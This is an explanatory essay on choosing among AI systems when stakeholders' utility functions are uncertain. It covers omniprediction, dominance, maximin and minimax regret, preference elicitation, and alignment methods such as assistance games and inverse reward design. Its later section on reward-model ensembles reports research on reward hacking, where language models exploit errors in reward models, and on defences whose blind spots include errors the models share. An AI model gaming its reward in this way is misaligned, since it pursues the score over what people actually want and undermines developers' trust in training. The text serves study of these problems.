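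1. Imagine a world in which each outcome really does occur with its forecast probability p(x). In that world, acting on p is optimal, so no rule in H does better.
2. If p is calibrated, users who act on it have nearly the same average loss in the real world as in the imagined one.
3. Suppose p is also multiaccurate, meaning that its errors are nearly uncorrelated with the outputs of the rules in H, after a transformation that depends on the loss. Then each rule also has nearly the same average loss in both worlds.
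4. If each of these gaps is at most ε, acting on p in the real world is at most 2ε worse than following the best rule in H.

### How much data it takes

A 2023 method based on this argument needed samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰ to reach error ε, so halving the error took about 1,000 times as much data. Minimising a single loss needs samples proportional to 1/ε², or four times as much data for half the error. Okoroafor and colleagues nearly closed the gap for a family that includes all bounded convex losses and all bounded proper ones. They replaced full calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average at each forecast value, with a weaker condition called proper calibration. It requires only that the errors roughly cancel out over all the cases with forecasts below any given threshold. This is enough because proper losses are mixtures of losses with a single threshold.

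Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that the full condition requires more data than omniprediction itself. Checking calibration at each value takes many cases with the same forecast, so the forecaster has to use few distinct values, while multiaccuracy may require finer distinctions. With n samples, the combined error can't shrink faster than n^(−2/5), compared with roughly n^(−1/2) for omniprediction. The efficient methods for omniprediction choose partly at random among many predictors, so two identical patients might get different forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani's algorithm for proper losses reaches the same rate as these methods without randomness. On simulated data and a set of sales forecasts, it had about the same error as the randomised methods, and both did better than methods that aim for full calibration.

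Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor need not be calibrated. In a simple case of their construction, half of all patients will fall ill, in a pattern too complicated for any rule in H to detect. A forecast of 50% for everyone is then an omnipredictor, because no rule in H does better. Raising the forecast to 100% for exactly those patients who will fall ill leaves every forecast at least as close to the truth as before, so the result is still an omnipredictor. But the average forecast is now 75%, and a hospital that added up the forecasts to plan its beds would expect 750 of every 1,000 patients to fall ill when only 500 will. Casacuberta and colleagues also showed that a stronger guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, does require a form of calibration. With that guarantee, users can also rely on the forecasts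 to estimate how much better or worse they are doing than a given rule in H. A developer who publishes probabilities for people to read should probably aim for the stronger guarantee.

### Subgroups, risk aversion and forecasts in sequence

An omnipredictor that works well on average may still fail a minority. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to every loss and every subgroup in a chosen collection. An intensive-care doctor making yes-or-no decisions about elderly patients could then use the same forecast as an actuary who wants precise probabilities for diabetics. If ε is the permitted error for the whole population, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² for a randomized predictor and 1/ε³ for a deterministic one. The permitted error is larger for smaller groups, reaching ten times ε for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

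When there are only two possible outcomes, every user needs just one probability. If the outcome is a quantity, such as the cost of a repair, its expected value is enough only for users who are indifferent to risk. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) covers risk-averse users too. Its method forecasts the averages of several functions of the outcome, from which each user can approximate their own expected loss. For risk-averse users, these functions could be scores capped at several levels, because their utility functions are weighted sums of capped scores. The data needed grows as a power of 1/ε, whereas earlier methods for such outcomes needed exponentially more. But it still grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the outcome, except for some special families of utility functions.

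Forecasting is harder when cases arrive one at a time and follow no fixed distribution. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, measure performance by regret, the total loss over T forecasts minus that of the best rule in H. They prove that no forecaster can keep regret low for all bounded proper losses at once. Even if H contains only two simple rules, there is always some sequence of cases and some loss for which regret is at least T/12. Users with a sharp threshold cause this problem, because whatever the forecaster does, one can afterwards find a threshold at which one of the two rules would have made no mistakes.

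Liu and colleagues achieved regret that grows only as the cube root of T for mixable losses, a smoother family that includes squared error, and proved that no method can do substantially better. Regret for sharp thresholds is also manageable, growing roughly as the square root of T, if the forecaster has a finite list of the thresholds in advance. Asking users for even a rough list of their possible cost ratios therefore helps.

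### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees are relative to the comparison class. If every rule in H works poorly for a particular user, an omnipredictor may too. Enlarging H strengthens the guarantee but requires more data.

The guarantees also assume that users know their own losses and respond optimally to the forecast. They don't cover a patient who treats a 10% risk as no risk, or a doctor who orders a scan for everyone regardless of the forecast. They also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If a bank refuses loans to everyone with a high forecast risk of default, it never learns whether they would have repaid, and the refusal may push some of them into financial difficulty.

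The size of ε matters most to people who fear a rare disaster, because the theorems measure ε relative to the largest possible loss. Suppose a user considers a missed danger 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and assigns them losses of 1 and 0.0001. Flagging every case then gives an average loss of at most 0.0001. An omnipredictor with ε = 0.01 could give this user an average loss about a hundred times as large and still satisfy the definition. Reducing ε to 0.0001 takes about 10,000 times as much data, and until then the user may be safer ignoring the forecast and flagging everything.

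## Choosing when no system dominates

When no candidate dominates all the others, the chooser can at least discard any that another candidate dominates. Among System A (4 or 6 with equal chance), System B (2 or 8 with equal chance) and System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0), the chooser can discard only B, because A dominates it at second order.

Systems A and C remain. Suppose the chooser knows that the stakeholder's utility function is u(x) = −exp(−ax), with a between 0.1 (almost indifferent to risk) and 2 (very cautious). The stakeholder prefers C when a is below about 1 and A when it is above, so neither system dominates the other even within this narrow class.

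### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility theory normally assumes completeness, which means that a person can always say which of two options is better or that they are equally good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version without this assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept the other standard assumptions, including transitivity and independence, and showed that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that may be incomplete. Independence means that if X is at least as good as Y, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Under these assumptions, a person finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every utility function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y.

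That is the definition of dominance over a utility class, so the same mathematics applies to one person who is unsure of their preferences and to a group of people whose preferences differ.

Incomparable options are not equally good. If a stakeholder found A and C equally good, adding 0.1 to both of A's scores would make A better than C. When A and C are incomparable, that improvement usually leaves them incomparable, as it does here.

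Treating incomparable options as interchangeable can leave a company with a worse system after several decisions. Suppose the company runs A. It can't say that C is worse than A, so it switches to C. Later it can't say that B is worse than C, because people with *a* above about 1.96 prefer B, so it switches to B. Each switch looks defensible, but the company now runs a system that A dominates.

### Keeping the status quo

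Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* proposes a rule that prevents this by keeping the status quo unless the alternative is better under every probability distribution being considered. Bewley meant the rule for people unsure of the probabilities, but it works equally well with a set of utility functions. A company that runs A and follows the rule never makes the first switch.

The rule makes the choice depend on history. A company that runs A keeps A, and a company that runs C keeps C, even if they serve identical customers. The rule can also preserve a harmful system. Suppose C is in use and each score of 0 is a serious injury. An update cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but lowers the usual score from 8 to 7.9. The mean falls from 7.92 to about 7.90, so a risk-neutral person slightly prefers C. If the class includes that person, the rule keeps C, which causes a hundred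 times as many injuries as the update would.

The rule keeps the existing system here partly because the class of utility functions is so broad. Everyone whose a is between 0.1 and 2 prefers the update, so a chooser who could rule out complete indifference to risk would adopt it. In a broad class, someone will always prefer the existing system, and one such preference is enough for the rule to keep it.

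Whether this bias is reasonable depends on where the default came from. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) compares criminal and civil law. When guilt can't be proved, a criminal court returns a verdict of "not guilty", a default that society chose deliberately. A civil court has no obvious default but must still rule for one side. A hospital choosing between two new chatbots is more like the civil court.

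A default can also carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension and accepts the default on the form. If the form's designer set the default to what most people choose, accepting it may be wise, but it can also lead many people to the same poor choice. An existing AI system deserves some deference if someone once compared it carefully with the alternatives, and much less if it was merely the first one adopted.

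### Building the class from a few answers

A chooser without a good default needs a way to rank A and C. Preference robust optimization, which Armbruster and Delage (2011) set out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete*, does this in three steps:

1. Start with every utility function that has some general property, such as being risk-averse, or S-shaped (risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses).
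2. Ask the stakeholder to compare a few gambles, and remove every function that contradicts an answer.
3. For each candidate, find the lowest expected utility that any remaining function gives it. Choose the candidate for which this figure is highest.

If there are finitely many possible scores, a linear program can find the lowest value, as in generalized stochastic dominance. Each answer adds a linear constraint on the utilities of those scores, and risk aversion adds a few more.

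For A and C, the relevant scores are 0, 4, 6 and 8. Let u(0) = 0 and u(8) = 1, and assume only that the stakeholder is risk-averse. C then has an expected utility of 0.99 under every function, while A's can be anything from 0.625 to almost 1, so neither dominates. Suppose the stakeholder says they prefer a sure 4 to a gamble with a 99.5% chance of 8 and a 0.5% chance of 0. Then u(4) is at least 0.995. By concavity, u(6) is at least 0.9975, so A's expected utility is at least 0.996 and A now beats C under every remaining function. The opposite answer would not have settled the matter, because u(4) could still be 0.994, which is high enough for A to beat C.

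Fitting one utility function to the stakeholders' answers is risky, because a few comparisons rarely determine a single function and an approximation ignores other plausible functions nearby (Armbruster and Delage, as reported by Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021, in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*). For AI systems the risk is greatest for the worst outcomes, because a smooth curve fitted to answers about ordinary outcomes may be badly wrong about disasters.

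### How the scale of utility changes the choice

Step 3 has a problem. Multiplying a utility function by 100, or adding a constant to it, leaves the person's preferences exactly as they were. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, point out that u and 100u can nevertheless lead to different decisions in a model that adds utilities to sums of money. The same thing happens when a chooser compares the expected utilities of different people to find the lowest. Here are the lowest values of A and C over the class with a between 0.1 and 2, calculated in four ways:

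| Measure | A's lowest value | C's lowest value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−ax) as it stands | −0.61 | −0.45 | C |
| Rescaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(8) = 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 | C |
| Rescaled so that u(8) = 0 and the slope at 8 is 1 | −758 | −44,430 | A |
| Certainty equivalent | 4.34 | 2.30 | A |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row. In the first row, the least cautious person has the lowest values, only because the formula gives that person larger negative numbers. In the third row, the most cautious person has the lowest values.

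The scaling in the second row is a common convention. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses it and correctly notes that it doesn't affect how a function represents one person's preferences. But the scaling does affect comparisons between functions. Under this convention, a 1% chance of falling from 8 to 0 lowers everyone's expected utility by exactly 0.01, whether they regard a 0 as a nuisance or a catastrophe.

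One way around the problem is to ask only whether a candidate is at least as good as a benchmark under every utility function considered. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) evaluates each option by its smallest advantage over a benchmark across those functions. Multiplying a utility function by 100 can change the size of that advantage but not its sign. The benchmark therefore works well as a minimum standard, but if the candidates that pass are ranked by the size of their advantage, the ranking can again depend on how each function is scaled.

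Certainty equivalents are another way to solve this problem, because they are in the units of the score and don't change when a utility function is rescaled. Armbruster and Delage include a version of their method that maximises the lowest certainty equivalent. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) worked out the theory behind this measure in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*. Their example is an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. A cautious person who thinks this gamble might be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to them will pay no more than $3,500 for it.

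They also proved that this is the only way to fill the gaps in a set of incomplete preferences if one follows the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty". The argument is short:

1. A gamble is at least as good as a sure score x under every function in the set exactly when its lowest certainty equivalent is at least x. For those values of x, the completed ranking must keep the gamble at least as high as x.
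2. For any higher x, at least one function favours the sure score. The person is in doubt, so the principle ranks the sure score at least as high as the gamble.
3. The gamble must therefore be exactly as good as its lowest certainty equivalent, and this fixes the ranking of all gambles.

The principle is easy to accept for a choice between a gamble and a sure outcome. But A and C are both gambles, and the theorem ranks them only by comparing each with sure scores that are not among the options.

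### Maximin or minimax regret

The maximin rule, applied to certainty equivalents, chooses the system whose lowest value is highest. The minimax regret rule looks at what each person would lose compared with their favourite system, and chooses the system for which the largest such loss is smallest. The two rules disagree about A and C:

| System | Value at a = 0.1 | Value at a = 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
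|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.95 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 2.93 |
| B | 4.56 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.96 |
| C | 7.88 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.03 |

Maximin picks A, but minimax regret picks C, because choosing A could leave the least cautious person 2.93 points worse off (7.88 − 4.95), while choosing C could leave the most cautious person only 2.03 points worse off (4.34 − 2.30).

The case for maximin is that it guarantees a minimum value. Whoever the stakeholder turns out to be, A is worth at least as much to them as getting 4.34 for certain. This matters most when the people affected by a system's failures didn't choose it and can't opt out of it. Haskell and colleagues suggest maximin for groups that can't reach a consensus. The group then judges each system by the utility function of the member who values it least.

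The problem with maximin is that its choice can depend entirely on one end of the class. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, only the most risk-averse member counts in a family of functions ordered by risk aversion, so using maximin here is equivalent to assuming a = 2. Maximin ranks B above C, although only people with a above about 1.96 agree. The chooser also usually knows least about the upper limit of a. If that limit were 1 instead of 2, maximin would pick C, by less than 0.01.

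In classes without such an ordering, maximin can also reverse a preference when every chance of winning is reduced by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of 95 subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, while 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility would switch. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that ranking options by their lowest certainty equivalent over just two utility functions can produce the switch. This is useful in a theory of how people behave but doubtful in a rule for choosing AI systems.

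Minimax regret takes account of what people give up. Hu and colleagues have an example with two jackets that makes the difference plain. One jacket is worth 0.9 to a shopper in one mood and 0.4 in another, and the other jacket is worth 0.5 in both. Maximin chooses the second jacket to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, at the risk of losing 0.4. Minimax regret chooses the first. (Hu and colleagues themselves would average over the moods, which requires some idea of how likely each one is.)

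In this example, the regret rule is also less sensitive to a badly set limit. It selects C until the upper limit on a reaches about 3.65. But it counts a lost point as equally serious anywhere on the scale. The least cautious person's loss of 2.93 points falls between scores of roughly 5 and 8, and the most cautious person's loss of 2.03 falls between roughly 2 and 4. If low scores mean that someone gets hurt, the most cautious person's loss may well be worse, even though it is smaller.

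The better rule depends on what the scores stand for. If a 0 is a useless answer the user can discard, minimax regret seems right, since choosing A would give up a lot of quality to protect people from very little. If a 0 is an injury to someone who had no say in the choice, A's guarantee is worth more than the lost quality, and maximin is easier to defend to the person injured. A chooser who finds maximin too strict can soften it. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a central function in the class as their best estimate and let the chooser decide how much weight to give to departures from it, so the difficulty becomes choosing the weights.

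### What one question can do

Asking stakeholders about their preferences is often better than arguing about rules. For example, the chooser could ask, "Would you rather have a system that always scores 5, or one that scores 4 or 8 with equal chance?" Stakeholders choose the gamble if their *a* is below about 0.61 and the sure 5 if it is above.

If the stakeholder chooses the gamble, C is better than A under every function left in the class, so the chooser needs no further rule. If the stakeholder chooses the sure 5, then a lies between 0.61 and 2. A and C are still incomparable, but A's largest regret falls from 2.93 to 1.92 while C's stays at 2.03, and both rules now pick A.

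The margin in that case is so thin that adding a system minimax regret rejects can change its choice, which is a further weakness of the rule. Suppose another developer offers a system that scores 10 with probability 0.988 and 0 otherwise. The least cautious of the remaining people like it best, so A's largest regret rises to 2.27. The new system's largest regret is 2.13 and C's stays at 2.03, so the rule now picks C instead of A. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because a system's lowest value doesn't depend on the other candidates.

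Replacing the sure 5 with about 4.67 would put the question's dividing line at a = 1, separating the people who prefer A from those who prefer C. Few people could reliably answer a question that precise, so round numbers may be better even though they leave some doubt.

A more serious worry is that the question doesn't mention a score of 0. The answer reveals the stakeholder's attitude to a 0 only because the class assumes that one number, a, governs their caution over the whole scale. The catastrophe-averse person of the earlier sections, who is indifferent to risk above a score of 2, would take the gamble because its average is 6. The chooser would then conclude that this person wants C, when they actually put C far below A. If the decision depends on a rare disaster, at least one question has to be about that disaster, like the earlier one about a sure 4 and a 0.5% chance of a 0.

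Recent elicitation methods avoid assuming a formula for the utility function. Zhang and colleagues describe the function by how much it rises between successive scores, so the possible functions form a polyhedron with one dimension per step. In each question, the person chooses between a gamble and a sure outcome, and the answer cuts off part of the polyhedron. The method then finds the polyhedron's centre and its longest axis, which is roughly the direction in which the chooser knows least, and looks for a question that cuts across that axis. The outcomes in the new question become extra points on the utility curve. The method requires no advance knowledge of whether the person is risk-averse, or where on the scale they stop being so, and it did particularly well in the researchers' numerical tests when such knowledge was missing.

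They aim to learn the whole function, but a chooser with two candidates needs less than that. The choice between A and C is the same whether a is 0.3 or 0.4, so finding out which is useless. A question is worth asking if its answer could change the choice, so the chooser should start from the candidates and work out which questions could do that.

All this assumes that people answer consistently. If someone strictly prefers P to Q on Monday and Q to P on Tuesday, no utility function fits both answers, and the class is empty. Hu and colleagues deal with this by treating the person's utility function as random. Answers can also go out of date. Liu, Chen and Xu give the example of wearing a mask, which people valued far more at the height of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. Someone's answer about chatbot errors could change just as much after a relative falls ill.

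### When the probabilities are unknown too

We have so far assumed that C's failure rate is exactly 1%. An evaluator who has seen 100 tests without a failure knows only that the rate is probably below about 3%. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which is about probabilities, from indecisiveness in tastes, which is about utilities. A chooser can easily have both.

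The best-known rule for uncertain beliefs comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). They gave conditions under which a person acts as if they considered several probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across them. This is the maximin rule applied to a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions.

Gilboa and colleagues later combined this rule with Bewley's, using two rankings. The "objective" ranking contains only the preferences that a person could convince others are right, and the "subjective" ranking contains those that others could not convince the person are wrong. Under their conditions, both rankings come from the same set of probability distributions. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively at least as good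 if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues modelled their theorem about caution on this result. Gilboa and colleagues say that their treatment shows how extreme the maximin rule is, and they mention a milder alternative in which the person uses one distribution from the set to complete the objective ranking.

Suppose C's failure rate lies between 0.1% and 3%, and a lies between 0.1 and 2 as before. C's lowest certainty equivalent, which occurs at the highest failure rate for the most cautious stakeholder, drops from 2.30 to 1.75, so maximin still picks A. The largest regret is now about 3.14 for A (at the lowest failure rate, with a near 0.45) and 2.58 for C, so minimax regret still picks C.

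More testing would narrow the range of possible failure rates, but it would change the choice only for people with a between about 0.73 and 1.56. Anyone less cautious prefers C even at a 3% failure rate, and anyone more cautious prefers A even at 0.1%. The most cautious person in the class would prefer C only if it failed less than about once in 5,900 uses. If the stakeholder might be at either end of the class, asking them another question would help more than running another thousand tests.

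Some methods accept incomplete information about both probabilities and utilities. *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information* requires limits on the probabilities, limits on the certainty equivalent of one simple gamble, and a few preferences between options. Vierø (2021) measures how incomplete a person's beliefs and tastes each are, using payments designed to reward honest answers. A chooser could use such a measure to decide whether to run evaluations or talk to stakeholders next.

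## Uncertainty about human values in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, face a version of the chooser's problem, because a developer has to give a system a goal without knowing exactly what people value. One long-standing response is to make the system uncertain about people's values and let it learn them. Most of these methods assign a probability to each possible set of values, whereas a utility class only lists the possibilities.

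### Assistance games and inverse reward design

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who always receive the same payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this payoff depend on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The assistant has to infer θ from what the human does, so it has a reason to watch and ask before acting. If θ were a stakeholder's degree of risk aversion, for example, the assistant could ask about it before choosing between System A (4 or 6 with equal chance) and System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0).

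Early studies used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values in a Minecraft-like environment. Finding the best strategy is still hard in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions only for problems in which the assistant can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. For repeated interactions, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that in the long run achieve at least about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When there are several humans, each may gain by misrepresenting their values, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) discusses.

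A reward function is the formula that scores how well a learning system is doing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her formula gives it an arbitrary value. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the formula literally, it may drive straight in.

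The alternative is for the robot to reason about how Alice came to write the formula:

1. It starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward function.
2. It assumes that Alice was more likely to write a formula if the resulting behaviour would score well on her true reward function in the environments she had in mind.
3. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Every possible value for lava would have led to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's formula is no evidence about lava, and the robot remains unsure whether lava is harmless or terrible.
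4. It draws a sample of reward functions from the updated distribution and takes the route whose worst evaluation across the sample is best.

On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It could avoid lava even without a lava detector, because its raw sensor readings were different there. It did less well when each square had already been labelled by a classifier trained only on familiar types of terrain. A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

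Step 4 is the maximin rule, which requires choosing where to put zero. If every possible reward function gives staying put a reward of zero, the robot moves only if moving is better than staying under every function in the sample, which is Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo. With a different zero, it may take a different route. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, setting zero at the average of the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were similar. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes a similar choice for language models. Before taking the lowest of several reward estimates, its method shifts each one so that its average over the data for a given prompt is zero.

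### Penalising disagreement among reward models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a learned function that scores replies and stands in for human judgement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman. A language model trained against any one of them may learn to exploit that reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

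A common defence is to train against several reward models and combine their scores. The developer can use the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

combined score = −β·log(average of exp(−r/β))

Here r is a reward model's score and β sets the degree of caution. The result approaches the average score as β grows and the minimum score as β shrinks to zero. The variance penalty is exact when the scores are normally distributed and approximate otherwise. The formula also gives the certainty equivalent of a gamble over which reward model is right, for a person with utility −exp(−ax), where a = 1/β.

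Suppose eight of ten models score a reply 8 and the other two score it 2, for an average of 6.8. At β = 0.5, the formula gives 2.8, while the variance penalty gives 0.4, which is lower than any model's score.

Banerjee and colleagues instead use the variance to adjust the usual training penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. They make the penalty heavier for replies whose scores are uncertain. They tested seven pairings of a small language model with a source of rewards, training 80 models with their method and 80 without it for each pairing. Their method left average reward about the same, but its variance across training runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower. Fewer runs ended up worse than the reference model, though the improvement varied widely. The share of such runs fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, but only from 48% to 41% for one version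 of Mistral-7B.

These figures measure how repeatable the training is, not how often a user gets a bad reply. Some of the improvement also has a simpler explanation. In the published algorithm, the ordinary method multiplies the penalty by 1, while the new method multiplies it by the variance of the reward. In one setting with a 100-point scale, the reported spread of the standard deviations implies an average variance of at least 17. A much heavier penalty keeps a model close to the reference model, which alone would make the runs more alike.

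A more basic limitation is that reward models can share errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement between models cannot reveal a shared error. Each model's score is the true quality of the reply plus an error. If the true quality were two points lower and every model's error two points higher, the scores would not change. The developer cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone, and so needs outside evidence, such as an answer key.

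Shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J). If ρ is positive, adding models cannot reduce this variance below ρσ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also compared six rules for using five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The other rules picked one for 7.5% to 10.8% of the problems, and none differed detectably from the average. The small model that produced the answers was rarely right, so this is a weak test of the differences between the rules.

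In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds. The method discounts a reward when the system's value estimates disagree with each other or when simulated human annotators do. Singha explicitly assumes that large reward errors occur only where disagreement is high. Errors that the estimates or annotators share violate this assumption, and measuring disagreement does not reveal the violation.

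### What holds under every prior

A chooser with a prior over utility functions can average each system's expected utility over that prior and rank every pair of systems, including pairs that dominance cannot rank. System X dominates system Y over a class of utility functions exactly when X is at least as good as Y under every prior on that class.

If X dominates Y, X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every function in the class, and therefore on average under any prior over the class. If X does not dominate Y, Y has higher expected utility under some function in the class, and therefore under a prior that puts all its weight on that function.

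The chooser can therefore apply dominance before settling on a prior. No prior over risk-averse utility functions makes System B (2 or 8 with equal chance) better than A, so the chooser can discard B. The choice between A and C does depend on the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising the mean of those functions. Someone who has a prior over utility functions and must choose once therefore behaves exactly like someone who is certain that the mean is the right one. The uncertainty affects the choice only if the chooser can learn more first, as in an assistance game, or deliberately penalises uncertainty.

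### A prior needs a common scale

Averaging expected utilities over several functions requires a common scale, just as looking for the lowest one does. Suppose the stakeholder's utility function is again −exp(−ax), and the chooser thinks a is equally likely to be 0.1 (almost indifferent to risk, and so in favour of C) or 2 (very cautious, and so in favour of A). The choice then depends on the scaling of the two functions:

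| Scaling | C's lead over A at a = 0.1 | C's lead over A at a = 2 | Average lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each function runs from 0 to 1 over scores 0 to 8 | 0.281 | −0.010 | 0.136 | C |
| Each function has marginal utility 1 at a score of 6 | 2.8 | −800 | −399 | A |

On the 0-to-1 scale, C averages 0.990 and A averages 0.854. That scale treats a fall from 8 to 0 as equally bad for both people. The other scale treats a slight improvement on a score of 6 as equally good for both. Because the cautious person's utility function is far steeper at low scores, this second scale gives enormous weight to that person's fall to 0. The choice of 6 is arbitrary, and equalising marginal utility at any score below about 3 would favour C.

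Better probability estimates may not help much. On the 0-to-1 scale, A is the better choice only if the chooser is more than 96.6% sure that a = 2. On the other scale, A is the better choice if that probability is above about 0.35%. Multiplying a utility function by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its odds by ten. Switching from the 0-to-1 scale to the other has the same effect as raising the odds that the stakeholder is the cautious person from even to about 8,100 to 1. A 50–50 prior therefore gives almost no guidance on which system to pick unless the chooser also reports the scale.

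Boutilier (2003) calls this kind of average "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how one represents each utility function. Dominance avoids the problem because it depends only on which system each function favours, not on how strongly. Averaging certainty equivalents also avoids it in a sense, and favours C (5.09 against 4.64), but it imposes another common scale by assuming that a point of score matters equally to both people.

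Philosophers face the same difficulty when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose one theory ranks options by lives saved and another by rights violated. Giving each theory a probability of one half doesn't determine how many lives are worth one violation. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that each has the same variance across the available options. With only A and C available and the two utility functions equally likely, this always produces a tie, because rescaling puts the options the same distance apart under each function. Adding B puts A ahead of C (0.43 against 0.30, in standard deviations), even though A dominates B.

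Reducing the number of utility functions under consideration may help. *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent with two actions, one leading to a known world and the other to a complicated lottery over many worlds. A vast number of utility functions over those worlds are possible, but only each function's value for the known world and expected value for the lottery matter. This makes the list of possibilities much shorter, but someone still has to decide how a difference under one function compares with a difference under another.

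### Bad outcomes and mistaken values

A penalty for uncertainty about values does not protect people from outcomes that everyone recognises as bad. If ten reward models all give C's failures 0 and its successes 8, they agree completely, so the penalty deducts nothing. Hahami and colleagues' formula has the same exponential form as the cautious stakeholder's utility function, but it penalises uncertainty about which reward model is right, not uncertainty about what the system will do.

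Suppose System V always behaves in the same way, and there is a 99% chance that people would value that behaviour at 8 and a 1% chance that they would value it at 0. For a single use, V has the same odds as C. Over 1,000 uses, C fails about ten times, while V either never fails or fails every time, so using V more often does not average out the risk. But people can discover a mistake about values and withdraw the system, so V may be safer for a small trial and more dangerous for a launch that would be hard to reverse.

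Some evaluation methods combine these two risks. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes running simulations that each draw a possible world and a possible set of values, then setting a limit on the tail average of the results. If each simulation covers one use, C and V get the same tail average. Evaluators using this method should also report the results separately for each set of values, so that a system like V stands out.

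Methods that learn values from people's choices can also confuse values with attitudes to risk. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared a robot's possible movements among pedestrians. Some of these users gave rare events too much weight and disliked losses more than they liked gains, as in cumulative prospect theory. For them, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that also estimated attitudes to risk, probably because it accounted for the users' caution by distorting its estimates of how much they valued the outcomes. When the simulated users did maximise expected utility, the simpler learner did better. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that the confusion can happen but not how common it is among real people.

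### Values that nobody measured

A utility class and a prior both fail if the true utility function depends on something the evaluation leaves out. Suppose X scores exactly one point more than Y in every interaction but also makes users dependent on it. The score doesn't measure this dependence, which users would consider as bad as losing two points. X dominates Y at first order on the scores, so every prior over functions of the score favours X. Reward models trained on those scores would also all rate X higher, so a penalty for disagreement between them would have no effect. Yet every user is better off with Y, and further tests with the same score would only make the chooser more confident in X.

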